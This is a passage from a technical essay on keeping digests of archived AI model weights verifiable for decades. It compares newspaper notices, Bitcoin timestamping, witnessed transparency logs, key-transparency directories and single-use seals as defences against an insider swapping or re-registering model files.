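A digest printed among a newspaper's classified ads is public, but hardly anyone pays attention to it. Letters Blogatory thought the newspaper a smart choice because a mass-printed page is much harder to alter than a website, but added that this matters only to people who go to the library to check. Libraries keep the page whether or not anyone reads it, so people can still use the notice to detect swapped weights decades later.

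A published digest reveals a swap only if someone compares the file with it. The Linux Mint fraud came to light within hours because users were comparing digests at the time. For an archived model, someone has to be assigned to do this, such as an outside auditor who checks the file against the printed digest once a year. The auditor should find the notice independently, since an insider who had published several digests could point to the one that matches the swapped file. The developer should also proofread the notice on the day it appears, while it can still be corrected.

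Newspapers are also disappearing from print. The Argus Leader, South Dakota's biggest newspaper, stopped printing in the state in 2021, according to CJR's *The Battle for Public Notices* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution announced that it would end its print edition on 31 December 2025, according to PNRC's *September 2025 Monthly Newsletter* (2025). Old notices survive because the libraries still have the issues. New notices in a digital-only newspaper are weaker evidence, since the publisher controls the main copy and can edit it. A developer who publishes every year can move to another newspaper, or to archives, when a newspaper stops printing. Digests on a website are in more danger, because past notices may be lost if the site closes.

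Expense is a fair objection to building a new ledger, as the ARCHANGEL partners found. The objection doesn't apply to OpenTimestamps, which uses Bitcoin and spreads the cost of one transaction over everyone who submits a digest.

Bitcoin's future is harder to judge. In *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), Rosenthal, usually a critic of Bitcoin, reluctantly defends it. He discusses a 2024 paper by Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady, who estimated that a majority of the mining power would cost about $6.77 billion and argued that trade in Bitcoin options and futures gives people a reason to attack. Such an attack mainly threatens recent blocks. An attacker with twice the power of all honest miners would need nine years to replace a nine-year-old block if mining power had stayed constant, and less if it had grown.

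A slow decline seems the more serious risk for an archive. Bitcoin's payments rely on 256-bit elliptic curves, the kind of cryptography that Valsorda suspects is already weakened. If people lost confidence in the currency, miners would leave, and after some decades cheap hardware might redo the old proof of work. An old path would still be sound because it contains only hashes, but anyone checking it would need another way to tell the genuine chain from a rewritten one.

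Copies of the block headers made before mining declined would show whether anyone had since rewritten the chain. Libraries could easily store the headers, which total 80 MB, and a newspaper could print the hash of one recent block, which fixes every block before it. The digest would then be as safe as the printed page, even if nobody had mined a block for twenty years.

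## Append-only logs held by separate organizations

A transparency log is easier to search than newspapers or Bitcoin. A newspaper notice is hard to rewrite but tedious to find, and Bitcoin holds only Merkle roots, so nobody can look up a model there. A transparency log is a public list that should only grow. Its operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries so that outsiders can detect if the operator removes or alters one. A developer can enter a model's name and digest, and a researcher can read the entry years later.

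### From website certificates to model digests

The best-known transparency logs hold website certificates. A browser accepts a website's key because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. Anyone who breaks into one of the hundreds of authorities can issue a false certificate for any site, as hackers did with keys stolen from DigiNotar. Such certificates used to go unnoticed most of the time, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021). Google developed Certificate Transparency in response. Authorities enter their certificates in public logs, browsers reject certificates that come without evidence that they were logged, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

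*How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) explains that browsers accept a log operator's signed promise to add a certificate to the log within 24 hours. An operator can break that promise, so a model developer should wait for proof that its entry is in the log.

The Go Checksum Database is a closer precedent for a log of models. Google runs it for Go, a programming language whose users share packages of code called modules. For every version of a module, Google logs the name, version number and hash. A log of models could use the same three fields. In a December 2025 article on transparency.dev, Valsorda explains that the Go software checks a proof from the log for each module it downloads, so module authors don't have to manage keys.

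### Proofs in a log of eight entries

Suppose a log has eight entries, each with a model's name and digest, and the developer's entry is the third. Hashing the entries gives h1 to h8, and the operator combines them in pairs:

```
                     root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
                  /                           \
      h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)            h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
         /            \                  /            \
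       h12            h34              h56            h78
      /   \          /   \            /   \          /   \
    h1     h2      h3     h4        h5     h6      h7     h8
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, it consists of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. As in the check of a single shard, the checker hashes the entry to get h3, computes h34, h1234 and the root in turn, and compares the result with the root that the operator signed. For a million entries, the proof has about 20 hashes. Before Certificate Transparency, Crosby and Wallach proposed a tree-based log to keep proofs short. They calculated that a proof from a classic hash chain might need 800 MB.

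A consistency proof shows that the log still contains all its earlier entries in the same order. Suppose someone saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. The proof is then a single hash, h5678. The checker computes H(h1234 ‖ h5678) and compares it with the new root. If the operator has since altered the third entry, the left half of the tree has a different hash, and the operator cannot supply an h5678 that makes the result match the new root without breaking the hash function.

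The proof is longer when the old log does not fill a complete half of the tree. If the old log had six entries, its root was H(h1234 ‖ h56), and the operator must supply h1234, h56 and h78. The checker uses h1234 and h56 to rebuild the old root, then all three to rebuild the new one.

### Two versions of one log

Both kinds of proof start from a root, and a dishonest operator can sign more than one. In a split view, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Suppose the operator is colluding with an insider at the AI company. The third entry holds d, the digest of the genuine model, in version A and d\*, the digest of a substitute, in version B. An auditor who tests the genuine model in 2027 sees version A. A researcher who checks the archive in 2035 sees version B and receives a valid inclusion proof for d\*. Consistency proofs will not reveal the fraud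 either, because the operator has only added entries to version B since 2027.

The auditor and the researcher can expose the fraud by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, are proof of cheating that anyone can verify. Laurie's specification for Certificate Transparency relies on such comparisons to detect misbehavior. Engineers call this exchange of roots between users "gossip".

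Gossip often fails when it is most needed. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who controls a victim's internet connection can block contact with everyone who holds the other root. Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* also concludes that gossip does not protect against a compromised system. Gossip is harder still in an archive, where years pass between checks and the 2027 auditor may have thrown the root away by the time the researcher asks for it. Oversight's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2*, written by a developer who had run their own log, notes that any new auditor likewise has no baseline to compare with.

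### How a log witness signs a root

A log witness is an outside party that keeps that baseline for people who arrive later. It signs a log's current root after checking that entries have only been added to the log. Unlike an archival witness, who attends the archiving of the weights, a log witness handles only roots and proofs, so it can be an unattended server.

The procedure comes from C2SP, a project that publishes open cryptographic specifications. Under its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the witness stores one item for each log it follows, the latest checkpoint. A checkpoint is a short text signed by the operator with the log's name, the number of entries and the root. Suppose the witness last signed the example log when it had four entries:

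1. The operator adds four entries and signs a new checkpoint with size 8 and the new root.
2. The operator's server sends the witness the old size, 4, the consistency proof, h5678, and the new checkpoint.
3. The witness checks the operator's signature and rejects logs and keys that it does not know.
4. The witness compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it returns the size it has on record, and the server can try again with the right proof.
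5. The witness combines h1234, from its own record, with h5678 and compares the result with the new root. If they don't match, it refuses to sign and may keep the request as evidence against the operator.
6. If everything matches, the witness saves the new checkpoint and then returns its signature, called a cosignature, with the current time.

The witness must save the checkpoint before it responds, and it must not process another request between checking the checkpoint and saving it. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could set its record back to an older, smaller log. If a log has not grown, the server can submit the same size again, and the witness signs only if the root is also the same. The protocol limits a consistency proof to 63 hashes, about 2 KB, which is enough for any log of practical size.

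The developer can then store the entry, its inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the cosignatures in one small file. Anyone with the public keys of the log and its witnesses can verify this file offline, even if the log's server no longer exists.

Each witness dates its cosignature by its own clock. This addresses the concern of the regulators in Fassbender's example that a log's operator could back-date the entry for a laboratory's weights. If three outside witnesses dated their cosignatures March 2027, the entry existed by then unless all three had wrong clocks or lied.

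### What a single cosignature does not show

A single cosignature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that particular witness, as Rasmus (2022) explained on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source log project. The witness's first cosignature on a log shows even less, because the witness has no earlier root to compare with the new one. A checker who sees one cosignature without the earlier ones cannot tell whether it was the first. Still, any cosignature means that the witness now has the information to notice if the entry later disappears.

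Witnesses also do not read the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. So if an insider enters the digest of the wrong model, every witness will still correctly sign the root.

To guard against split views, checkers require cosignatures from a quorum of witnesses, such as three out of five, before they trust an inclusion proof, as *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends. How much this helps depends on when the fraud starts. If the quorum is k of N witnesses, an operator who prepared the split view from the beginning can show version A to some honest witnesses and version B to the others. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − N members, who would have to sign both versions, so the operator needs at least that many dishonest witnesses. An operator who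 rewrites the log years later, when all the honest witnesses have followed version A, needs k dishonest ones.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view from the start | Dishonest witnesses needed for later rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 10 |

A majority rule is therefore weak against a split planned in advance. An insider planning such a split for an AI archive must have the substitute's digest by the time the developer registers the model. The higher number in the last column applies to an insider who does not train a substitute until 2035.

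The C2SP protocol still lets an operator show checkers the current log while showing an old version to monitors, who read all the entries and look for ones that should not be there. The protocol text acknowledges this gap, but in April 2026 its section on how monitors should obtain cosigned roots still read "TBD".

### The CoSi experiments

Large groups of witnesses are harder to corrupt. If 2,001 of 3,001 witnesses must cosign, a split view takes 1,001 dishonest witnesses. Syta and colleagues built CoSi in 2015 to test whether groups this large could work in practice.

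CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree so that the operator doesn't have to collect thousands of separate signatures and each checker doesn't have to verify them all. Each witness combines the signatures from the witnesses below it with its own and passes the result up. The final signature is usually under 100 bytes, and a checker can verify it almost as quickly as an ordinary one. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them, so a checker can decide whether enough took part.

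The team simulated the witnesses on up to 32 machines, with a delay of 200 milliseconds for each exchange between them. With 8,192 witnesses, a round of signing took slightly over two seconds on average. Collecting the signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses, but beyond 8,192 the results partly reflect how many witnesses had to share each machine. The team also added CoSi to Google's log server for Certificate Transparency by changing only 315 lines.

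These experiments measured computing and network use, and both were low. They could not measure how hard it is to recruit thousands of independent organizations as witnesses, because one research team ran all the witnesses. CoSi could also take only seconds to collect the hundreds of signatures that Haber and Stornetta's scheme needs, if someone had recruited the witnesses.

### Witness networks in 2026

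The networks that exist a decade later are much smaller, and most of their witnesses are still test systems. Google lists one witness for development, which it says nobody should rely on, and one for staging, the last stage before regular use. It is still preparing a production witness. The network operator IPng Networks also has one witness for testing and one for staging. According to its *Certificate Transparency*, its production witness has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* tells users to expect bugs.

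Another network consists of 15 small ArmoredWitness devices, which volunteers keep in different places. The Google team that designed the device operates the network, and according to transparency.dev, all 15 depend on that one team's reputation.

Sigsum is the closest to regular use. It publishes a ready-made production policy, a file that specifies which logs and witnesses the checking software trusts and how many cosignatures it requires. According to *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026), the policy has two logs, run by the Swedish companies Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three witnesses, run by those two companies and Tillitis. Rudberg calls it a weakness that all three companies have the same parent. Sigsum plans to publish stronger policies as more witnesses become available, and will leave the old ones unchanged so that old proofs still pass.

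A witness that is sometimes offline does little harm to a model archive, because the developer needs only one set of cosignatures per entry and can wait a day for it. It matters more that the witness keeps its records and its key. If an operator resets a test witness, the witness loses its record of the last root and will sign a rewritten log as if it were new. Google reserves the right to do this with its development witness. IPng has promised to support its staging witness until December 2029, with a new key every year.

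Demand for production witnesses may soon grow. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for website certificates, includes cosignatures from parties other than the certificate authority. If browsers adopt it, model developers could use witnesses that other people pay for.

### Signing models with Sigstore

AI developers can already record model signatures in a public log. The OMS software, which lists and hashes a model's files, can sign the list through Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process. The developer's training software authenticates to Sigstore's certificate authority with a login token, and the authority issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the list of files, sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's log, Rekor, and stores the log's inclusion proof with the model. The stated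 purpose is to prevent a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name unnoticed.

Suppose an insider swaps an archived model in 2035. They can log in, obtain a new certificate and sign the substitute, which adds a new entry to Rekor. They cannot delete the original entry from 2027, but a checker who doesn't know about that entry won't notice the swap. Sigstore's *Rekor* says that users can look up entries by public key or by file. The newer version, Rekor v2, has no search index, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* tells users to keep the inclusion proofs with their files. The archival witnesses should hold copies of the proofs too, as with a Bitcoin path.

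A public log entry includes the signer's identity and, in some setups, the automated workflow that produced the signature, according to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). A competitor could therefore notice that a company has signed a model it has not announced. The signed document's contents are better protected, because the newest software for Rekor v2 sends the log only a hash of the document.

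The software that checks the log entry can also have flaws. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing other kinds of software, had one until 2026. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* explains that Cosign would accept a crafted proof file whose log entry did not refer to the file being checked. An attacker could therefore present a genuine entry for one file as evidence for another. The flaw did not affect the log itself, so repeating the check with a corrected version of Cosign gives the right answer.

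### Does logging make split views impossible?

When Google announced the first stable version of the model-signing software in April 2025, it recommended Sigstore partly because of its public log. Google said public logging "ensures that split-view attacks are not possible", so that every user would get exactly the same model.

This claim was too strong in 2025 and still is. An inclusion proof from Rekor shows that an entry is in the version of the log behind one signed root. To establish that everyone else sees the same version, someone has to compare roots. Outsiders had done some of this, since transparency.dev lists Sigstore's log among those followed by OmniWitness, an earlier witness network. But *Taming the Wild West of ML* has users verify a model with the certificate and the inclusion proof, without cosignatures. A user who follows these steps would accept a model from a split view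 even if a witness elsewhere had refused to sign that view's root.

When Sigstore's developers released Rekor v2 in October 2025, they wrote that it would "soon" include witnessing, to give stronger guarantees that the log only grows. Sigstore released version 2.0.1 on 10 November 2025. The release notes list "Enable log witnessing" among the changes but do not name any witnesses for the public log.

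Sigstore had planned to make Rekor v2 the default for new signatures, but in 2026 it announced that its public service would keep v1 as the default for the foreseeable future, mainly so that users would not have to change their software twice. Rekor v2 is running and developers can choose it, but those who keep the default settings get an entry in the v1 log, which lacks built-in witnessing.

A company can sign two different models under one name and log both, and the witnesses will have no reason to object. Even a perfectly witnessed log therefore would not support Google's conclusion that every user gets the same model.

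A split view of Rekor is still not an easy attack, because the insider would need help from whoever controls the log's signing key. Much of the software industry also uses the log, so any outsider with a saved root might expose the fraud. A developer can make the attack harder by saving a checkpoint on the day of registration. If the archival witnesses keep copies, or a newspaper prints the root, a researcher in 2035 can request a consistency proof from that checkpoint to the current one.

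### A log run by the developer

A company that does not want to publish anything about its models can run its own log. The software is free, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2* has a version for private use that needs only an ordinary file system. But if nobody outside the company holds a root, the log is no better than a hash chain in the company's own storage. Oversight's developer ran a correct log of this kind and gave it up because "nobody trusts my log server".

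Witnesses can make such a log trustworthy without reading its entries. In the C2SP protocol they receive only the log's size, its root hash and proofs made of hashes, so the company can keep the entries secret. Valsorda needed fewer than 500 lines of code to add a log, with witnesses and tools for reading it, to a keyserver, a service for looking up people's encryption keys. The keyserver's own operator runs the log. C2SP designed its witnesses to handle large numbers of rarely active logs, which suits an archive that adds a few models a year. IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs.

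| | Developer's log, no witnesses | Developer's log, with witnesses | Public log, with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rewrite an entry | An insider alone | An insider with enough dishonest witnesses | The log's operator with enough dishonest witnesses |
| Who can read the entries | The company | The company | Anyone |
| How a rewrite comes to light | It may never | Witnesses refuse to sign | Witnesses refuse to sign, or readers notice |

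Outsiders cannot look for suspicious entries in a secret log, even if it has witnesses. Trail of Bits warns that a log loses much of its benefit if nobody watches the new entries, and only the company can watch a secret log. When a check is due, the company shows the researcher one entry with its inclusion proof, and the researcher cannot see the rest of the log.

An insider could also abandon the old log and start another under a new name. Witnesses will sign its first root, since they have nothing to compare it with, but their cosignatures will carry dates from 2035. The company should therefore publish the log's name and public key at the start, so that researchers know which log to ask for. It can also have the witnesses sign the current root again every day, to show that the log still existed on that day and that nobody had rewritten it.

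### How real logs have failed

Browser makers expect Certificate Transparency log operators to explain failures, so there is a long public record of them. The known cases are accidents, software bugs and a break-in, not deliberate split views.

One damaged bit ended the log Yeti 2022. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service, Cert Spotter, raised an alert because the root it had computed from its copy of the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not match the one the operator had signed. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, then flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn until he found a value that fitted the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed one bit before the operator signed the root.

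The operator could not repair the log. Finding a certificate that matched the damaged hash would have meant breaking SHA-256, and signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have looked exactly like a split view, so the operator closed the log to new entries. The other entries should still have valid inclusion proofs, since only one hash in the bottom row was wrong. But if the damaged entry had been a model's digest, the developer could never have proved its inclusion. Software should therefore verify an inclusion proof as soon as it arrives, while the developer can still register the digest again.

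Bugs have had similar effects. A software error put two entries with incorrect data into one of IPng's logs, and IPng retired the log on 8 September 2025, about two weeks after launching the series (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*). That summer, Cloudflare's Raio logs lost parts of their published trees. An outsider reported the problem, which Cloudflare's own monitor had detected without sending an alert (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). In 2023, operators of the log Sabre misconfigured its signing key during an upgrade, and the log issued invalid receipts for almost a day before anyone noticed (Ristić, 2023, *Sabre CT Log Issued Invalid SCTs*).

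Logs have also accepted entries they should have rejected. In November 2015, two of Google's logs accepted three certificates with invalid signatures because the software let a certificate through when it encountered something it did not support (Hurst, 2016, *INCIDENT RESPONSE*). Because a log of model digests has less to check on arrival, it has fewer chances to make this mistake, but an entry also provides little information about the model.

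In the most serious case, the certificate company DigiCert found on 3 May 2020 that intruders had entered the servers of its log CT2 the evening before, through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. The intruders were running other services on the machines and did not seem to realize that they could reach the log's signing key. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote that DigiCert could not prove whether they had taken the key and would assume they had. He asked browser makers to distrust everything after the last root signed before the break-in. That root separated the sound entries from the doubtful ones, as a saved checkpoint would for a model archive.

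These intruders were easy to notice, but a quieter thief could have kept the key for months and signed a false version of the log to show only to chosen victims. If checkers had required cosignatures, the thief would also have needed witnesses to cosign the false version.

Chrome applies the same rules to accidental and intentional misbehavior by logs because it cannot tell them apart, as O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*. Chrome and Apple require receipts from several logs for each certificate. In 2021 the number ranged from two to five, depending on how long the certificate was valid. Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, and Ayer found that none of the failures had affected web users.

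A model developer can easily follow this rule by entering the digest in at least two logs with different operators and software. An archived model has to last much longer than a certificate, so it is more likely to outlive any single log.

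## Several digests registered for one model

A developer can enter the same digest in two logs to protect against losing one of them, but registering two different digests for one model defeats the purpose of anchoring. A timestamp does not prevent this, because a Bitcoin path or a newspaper notice proves only that a digest existed by a certain date. A researcher checking whether an archived file is the original also needs to know that the company registered no other digest for that model.

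### Registering two digests and choosing later

Suppose a company archives model M on 12 March 2027. An insider has two versions ready, the genuine weights W and an altered copy W\*, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute both digests, d and d\*, and timestamp both in Bitcoin that day.
2. Put W in the archive and keep W\* somewhere private.
3. Wait until 2035, when it is clear which version is more convenient.
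4. Either leave W in place and hand over the timestamp for d, or overwrite W with W\* and hand over the timestamp for d\*.

Whichever file the researcher receives matches its own digest, which dates from March 2027. Both timestamps are true, so the insider needs no forgery, hash collision or accomplice. The attack requires W\* to exist on archiving day, so it is useless to someone who trains a substitute in 2035. But an insider can stamp hundreds of versions for free with OpenTimestamps, and nobody can find the unused ones by searching Bitcoin.

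When Todd announced OpenTimestamps, he warned that timestamping one record does not rule out a conflicting one. He imagined a dispute over whether a colleague had written X or Y in a chat the year before. A timestamped chat log would not settle it, because anyone who foresaw the dispute could have stamped two conflicting logs. Todd (2022), in *Why OpenTimestamps does not "linearize" its transactions*, defended the limitation as a tradeoff for a service that is essentially free, and wrote that schemes that prove uniqueness take much more engineering.

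People have used the same trick to fake predictions. After Germany won the 2014 World Cup final 1–0, a Twitter account turned out to have predicted the score, the scorer and the goal in extra time. Maloy (2014), in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*, relayed the method, which is to guess every outcome on a locked account, delete the wrong guesses and then unlock the account. Somebody had saved a picture of this account before the deletions. Lumley (2014), in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, concluded that Twitter can prove you made a prediction but not that you didn't also make a different one. He made exceptions for predictions that many people had shared before the event and for a single tweet describing something extremely improbable.

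Hashing hides the wrong guesses even better. A forecaster can appear to foresee the winners of ten matches by publishing the hashes of all 1,024 possible lists and later revealing only the correct list. In *Predic-tweet*, shabda describes this weakness and proposes requiring forecasters to reveal what they hashed.

Lumley's first exception carries over to model archives. If thousands of people saw d announced as the digest of M in 2027, an insider will struggle to pass off d\* as M's digest in 2035. The second exception does not carry over, because having the digest of a file you made yourself is not improbable.

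### Counting only the first entry

The simplest remedy is to count only the first entry under a model's name. The insider can still register both digests, but must choose their order in 2027, before knowing which version will be convenient. If the insider already prefers W\*, they can register d\* first, and then only someone who examines the archived model at the time can catch the fraud.

The rule works only if entries are recorded in order. A transparency log does this, but a single Bitcoin block cannot order two digests inside it. The company must also name the log in advance. Otherwise, d could be the first entry for M in one log and d\* the first in another.

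The Go Checksum Database applies a similar rule to software. In proposing it, Cox and Valsorda (2019) wrote that even a module's author should not be able to change a published version. When somebody first asks for a version, Google's server fetches the public code and records its hash. A log of secret weights has to take the digest from the developer instead.

Who may register a digest therefore matters. In a talk on transparency logs, Valsorda asked what the entries are, who can add them and who monitors them. If anyone could add an entry for M, a prankster could register a false digest an hour before the launch, and the real one would come second. So the log should accept entries for M only if they are signed with a key the company announced earlier.

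*snaproot* (2026), a system that writes file hashes into a blockchain, deliberately lets several parties register the same hash. The earliest entry proves only that the file existed by that date. Searching for a hash finds other registrations of the same file, but not a different file registered for the same model.

### Monitors

Someone has to read all the entries to know which came first. The researcher can't rely on a search for the model's name, because a log cannot prove that a search returned every match, as transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out. An operator who colludes with the insider could show the second entry and leave out the first.

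A monitor avoids this by downloading every entry, recomputing the root to confirm that its copy is complete, and looking for two hashes under one name and version. Free software does this for Go's database and keeps polling for new entries. Monitoring models would take little work, since even 100,000 entries of 300 bytes each total 30 MB.

Only a website's owner can tell whether they ordered a certificate issued for the site. An AI company is in the same position with its models, but the log has to guard against the company's own insiders. A log of models should therefore work like Go's module log, where anyone can spot a second digest for the same version. *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a talk on software transparency, likewise lets anyone who can see the list check for several digests under one name and version.

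Strangers can do this only if the entries contain readable names. A Sigsum entry holds a checksum, a signature and a hash of the signer's key, but no name. A monitor who knows the company's key could see that it signed two checksums in March 2027, but not that both were for M. According to Sigsum's design document, the system is secure if a monitor can discover every signed checksum that a user would accept. Accepting a bare Bitcoin path for M does not meet that condition, because no monitor could have found the other path.

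The researcher and the monitor must also see the same log. Niels noted on Sigsum's mailing list that if the two trust entirely different log witnesses, the operator can show each a different tree. They should therefore agree on at least some witnesses in advance.

### Directories with one value per name

Messaging services have a similar problem. When Alice wants to write to Bob, her phone gets Bob's encryption key from the service, and a dishonest service could supply its own key instead and read the messages. Key transparency addresses this with a directory in which each name has only one current key. An archive's directory would list each model's name with its digest.

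*Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft standard dated 2 November, structures the directory as a prefix tree. The software turns each name and version number into a string of bits and walks down from the root, going left at a 0 and right at a 1. Each string leads to one place, so a tree with a given root can hold at most one digest for version 1 of M. Whenever the tree changes, the operator adds its new root and the time to an append-only log. *Fortress* (2026), a related protocol for users' keys, explains that a server can therefore give two answers for one name only by producing two different digests of the directory for the same period. An insider would then need a split view, which log witnesses can detect.

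A directory can also prove one answer without revealing the others, so a company could keep the names of its unreleased models private. But the design guards against a dishonest operator and assumes that the owner of each name is honest. In *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), the owner regularly checks the name for unexpected changes. Bob has good reason to do this, but M's name belongs to the company, which can't be assumed honest here, so an outside monitor has to check it instead.

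The draft also lets operators delete versions after a set lifetime, except for the newest. This makes sense for encryption keys, but an archive most needs its oldest entry, so its operators would have to turn deletion off.

McMillion requires the names in a directory to be unique and visible to users. If the directory listed only internal serial numbers, the operator could cheat when translating usernames into them, which McMillion considers equivalent to having no key transparency. An insider could similarly register d under "Model M" and d\* under "Model M, March build", so the company should register the exact name that customers saw, and researchers should reject any other.

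### Single-use seals

Peter Todd's single-use seals give uniqueness without a directory. A seal has a unique identifier, and its owner can close it over only one message. Todd defines two operations:

Close(l, m) → w

Verify(l, w, m) → true or false

Close binds the seal l to the message m and produces a proof w. The seal is secure if no attacker can make Verify return "true" for two different messages with the same seal. *Single-use-Seal Implementation* (Todd, 2019) compares a seal to a key that can sign only once. It notes that mathematics alone cannot enforce this limit, so a seal must rely on something else, such as trust or Bitcoin's proof of work.

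In the version based on trust, a notary creates a key for each seal, uses it to sign one message, and then destroys the key. A dishonest notary could sign a second message with the same key, but anyone who obtained both signed messages could prove the fraud.

The Bitcoin version relies on the rule that nobody can spend the same coin twice. In January 2027, the company announces that a particular small sum of bitcoin is the seal for its next model. In March, it spends that sum in a transaction containing the hash of a statement that gives the model's name, the digest d and the sum that will be the next seal. An insider can still put d\* into Bitcoin, but not in a transaction that spends the announced sum. Todd demonstrated a chain of such seals with real transactions for an imaginary exchange's daily accounts. He then offered readers the wallet, because even someone with its keys cannot spend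 the same coins again.

Everyone still has to agree on the first seal, because an insider who announced one seal to the auditor and another in a newspaper would have two chains to choose from. But each statement names the next seal, so a single well-publicized announcement can cover every later model. Closing a seal takes one Bitcoin transaction, which is affordable for a company that archives a few models a year.

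For larger numbers of seals, Todd describes a ledger in which many seals share a transaction. As under the first-entry rule, the first valid signature counts, but here the proof also shows that no earlier ledger entry contained one. The ledger's keeper cannot forge a seal's closure but can refuse to publish it. By Todd's worst-case estimate, each ledger update adds about 3 KB to the proof, so if a seal is open for ten weeks before its model arrives, weekly updates add about 30 KB.

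### Replacing a digest openly

Allowing only one digest forever would be too strict. A developer may discover a missing file, or may have to save the weights in a new format because no current software reads the old one. The log should then accept a superseding entry that names the digest it replaces and gives the reason:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | M, version 2 |
| Digest | d₂ |
| Supersedes | d₁, registered on 12 March 2027 |
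| Reason | Old file format no longer supported |
| Method | Name, version and settings of the conversion program |

The old entry stays in the log, and tests that refer to d₁ still apply to the old files. The company's stated reason for the change is an unverified claim, but others can use the conversion method to test it. If the conversion lost no information, a checker can convert the new files back and hash them, which should give d₁. This works even if the original files are gone, provided the checker can reproduce their exact layout. A compressed version cannot be converted back, so a witness has to repeat the compression from the original files before anyone deletes them.

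Repairs seldom need a new digest, because restoring a damaged shard from an intact backup also restores the original digest, d₁. If a company asks for a new digest after a "repair", the new bits differ from the original ones. The two manifests show which shards changed, so researchers can decide whether to trust the rest.

Moving to another log calls for a similar entry. McMillion suggests that the operator put a "tombstone" under each name in the old log to direct searchers to the new one. Without a tombstone, a company could leave d in the old log and register d\* in the new one, and a researcher might find only d\*.

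### A model that nobody registered

An insider can sidestep all these rules by registering nothing. If the company then presents a file as M in 2035, there is no outside digest to check it against. Cox and Valsorda addressed the same problem by treating a missing entry as a hard failure, since otherwise an attacker could block access to the database and make every version appear genuine. An archive should likewise count a model without an entry as having failed the check.

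The company might reply that it did register M but lost the proof. A directory can refute this, because a prefix tree can also prove that a name is absent. *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* describes the same ability in timestamping, where a round's digest can prove that a given document was not in that round.

A missing registration is best caught early, because a late one protects the file only from then on. Every month, a monitor can compare a company's public models with the entries in the log and ask about any that are missing. Models used only inside the company are harder to check, because outsiders may not know they exist.

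### Three cases

Suppose the company has announced its log and signing key in advance, M's public name is the only valid one, and a monitor reads every entry.

Suppose the log receives one digest for model M at 10:00 on 12 March 2027 and a different one at 16:00, and the later entry does not mention the earlier one. The first digest counts and the second has no effect, whatever the company says in 2035. The monitor should nevertheless report the second entry that day, while an auditor can still compare both files with the model in public service. If the second file is the correct one, the company can register a superseding entry that explains the mistake. If the company wanted to archive both a full and a compressed version, it should have listed them in one manifest.

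In another case, the company registers d₁ on 12 March and supersedes it with d₂ on 19 March because the first manifest left out the tokenizer. The monitor compares the manifests and finds the same hash for every weight shard. Since a false tokenizer can change what the model does, the auditor also runs the corrected version and compares its answers with the public service's. If the answers agree, d₂ becomes the reference. If the company refuses the comparison, d₁ remains the reference and the archive is incomplete.

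In March 2037, the company registers d₃ for M and explains that it has re-encoded the weights. It has had a decade to prepare a substitute, and the public service that the auditor used in 2027 has closed, so the decision depends on whether an outside checker can verify the conversion. If the checker converts the new files back and gets d₂, or still has access to the old files and can produce d₃ from them, d₃ becomes the reference. Otherwise d₂ remains the reference and the new files fail the check, even if the company is telling the truth when it says that the old format is obsolete and the backup was lost. Researchers can still study the new files, but only as files the company registered in 2037.

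## What makes the holders of a digest independent

Witnesses, newspapers, archives and logs protect a digest by leaving copies of it with other people. This works only if an insider cannot reach all the copies in the same way. If five organizations each keep a model's digest but all rent storage from one company, an administrator there may be able to change every copy.

The holders are independent if no single person, order, payment or fault can change enough of their records to make a false digest pass. How many records are enough depends on how many holders must confirm a digest before the checker accepts it. Suppose a developer gives the digest to five holders, and researchers accept a digest once three of them confirm it. Two holders can then share an owner or a data center without much harm, but no single person or event should be able to change the records of three.

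### What holders can have in common

Baker, Shah and colleagues argue in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that extra copies of a file help little unless the copies are independent. The independence of a digest's holders depends mainly on how much they differ in management, jurisdiction, funding, hosting and software.

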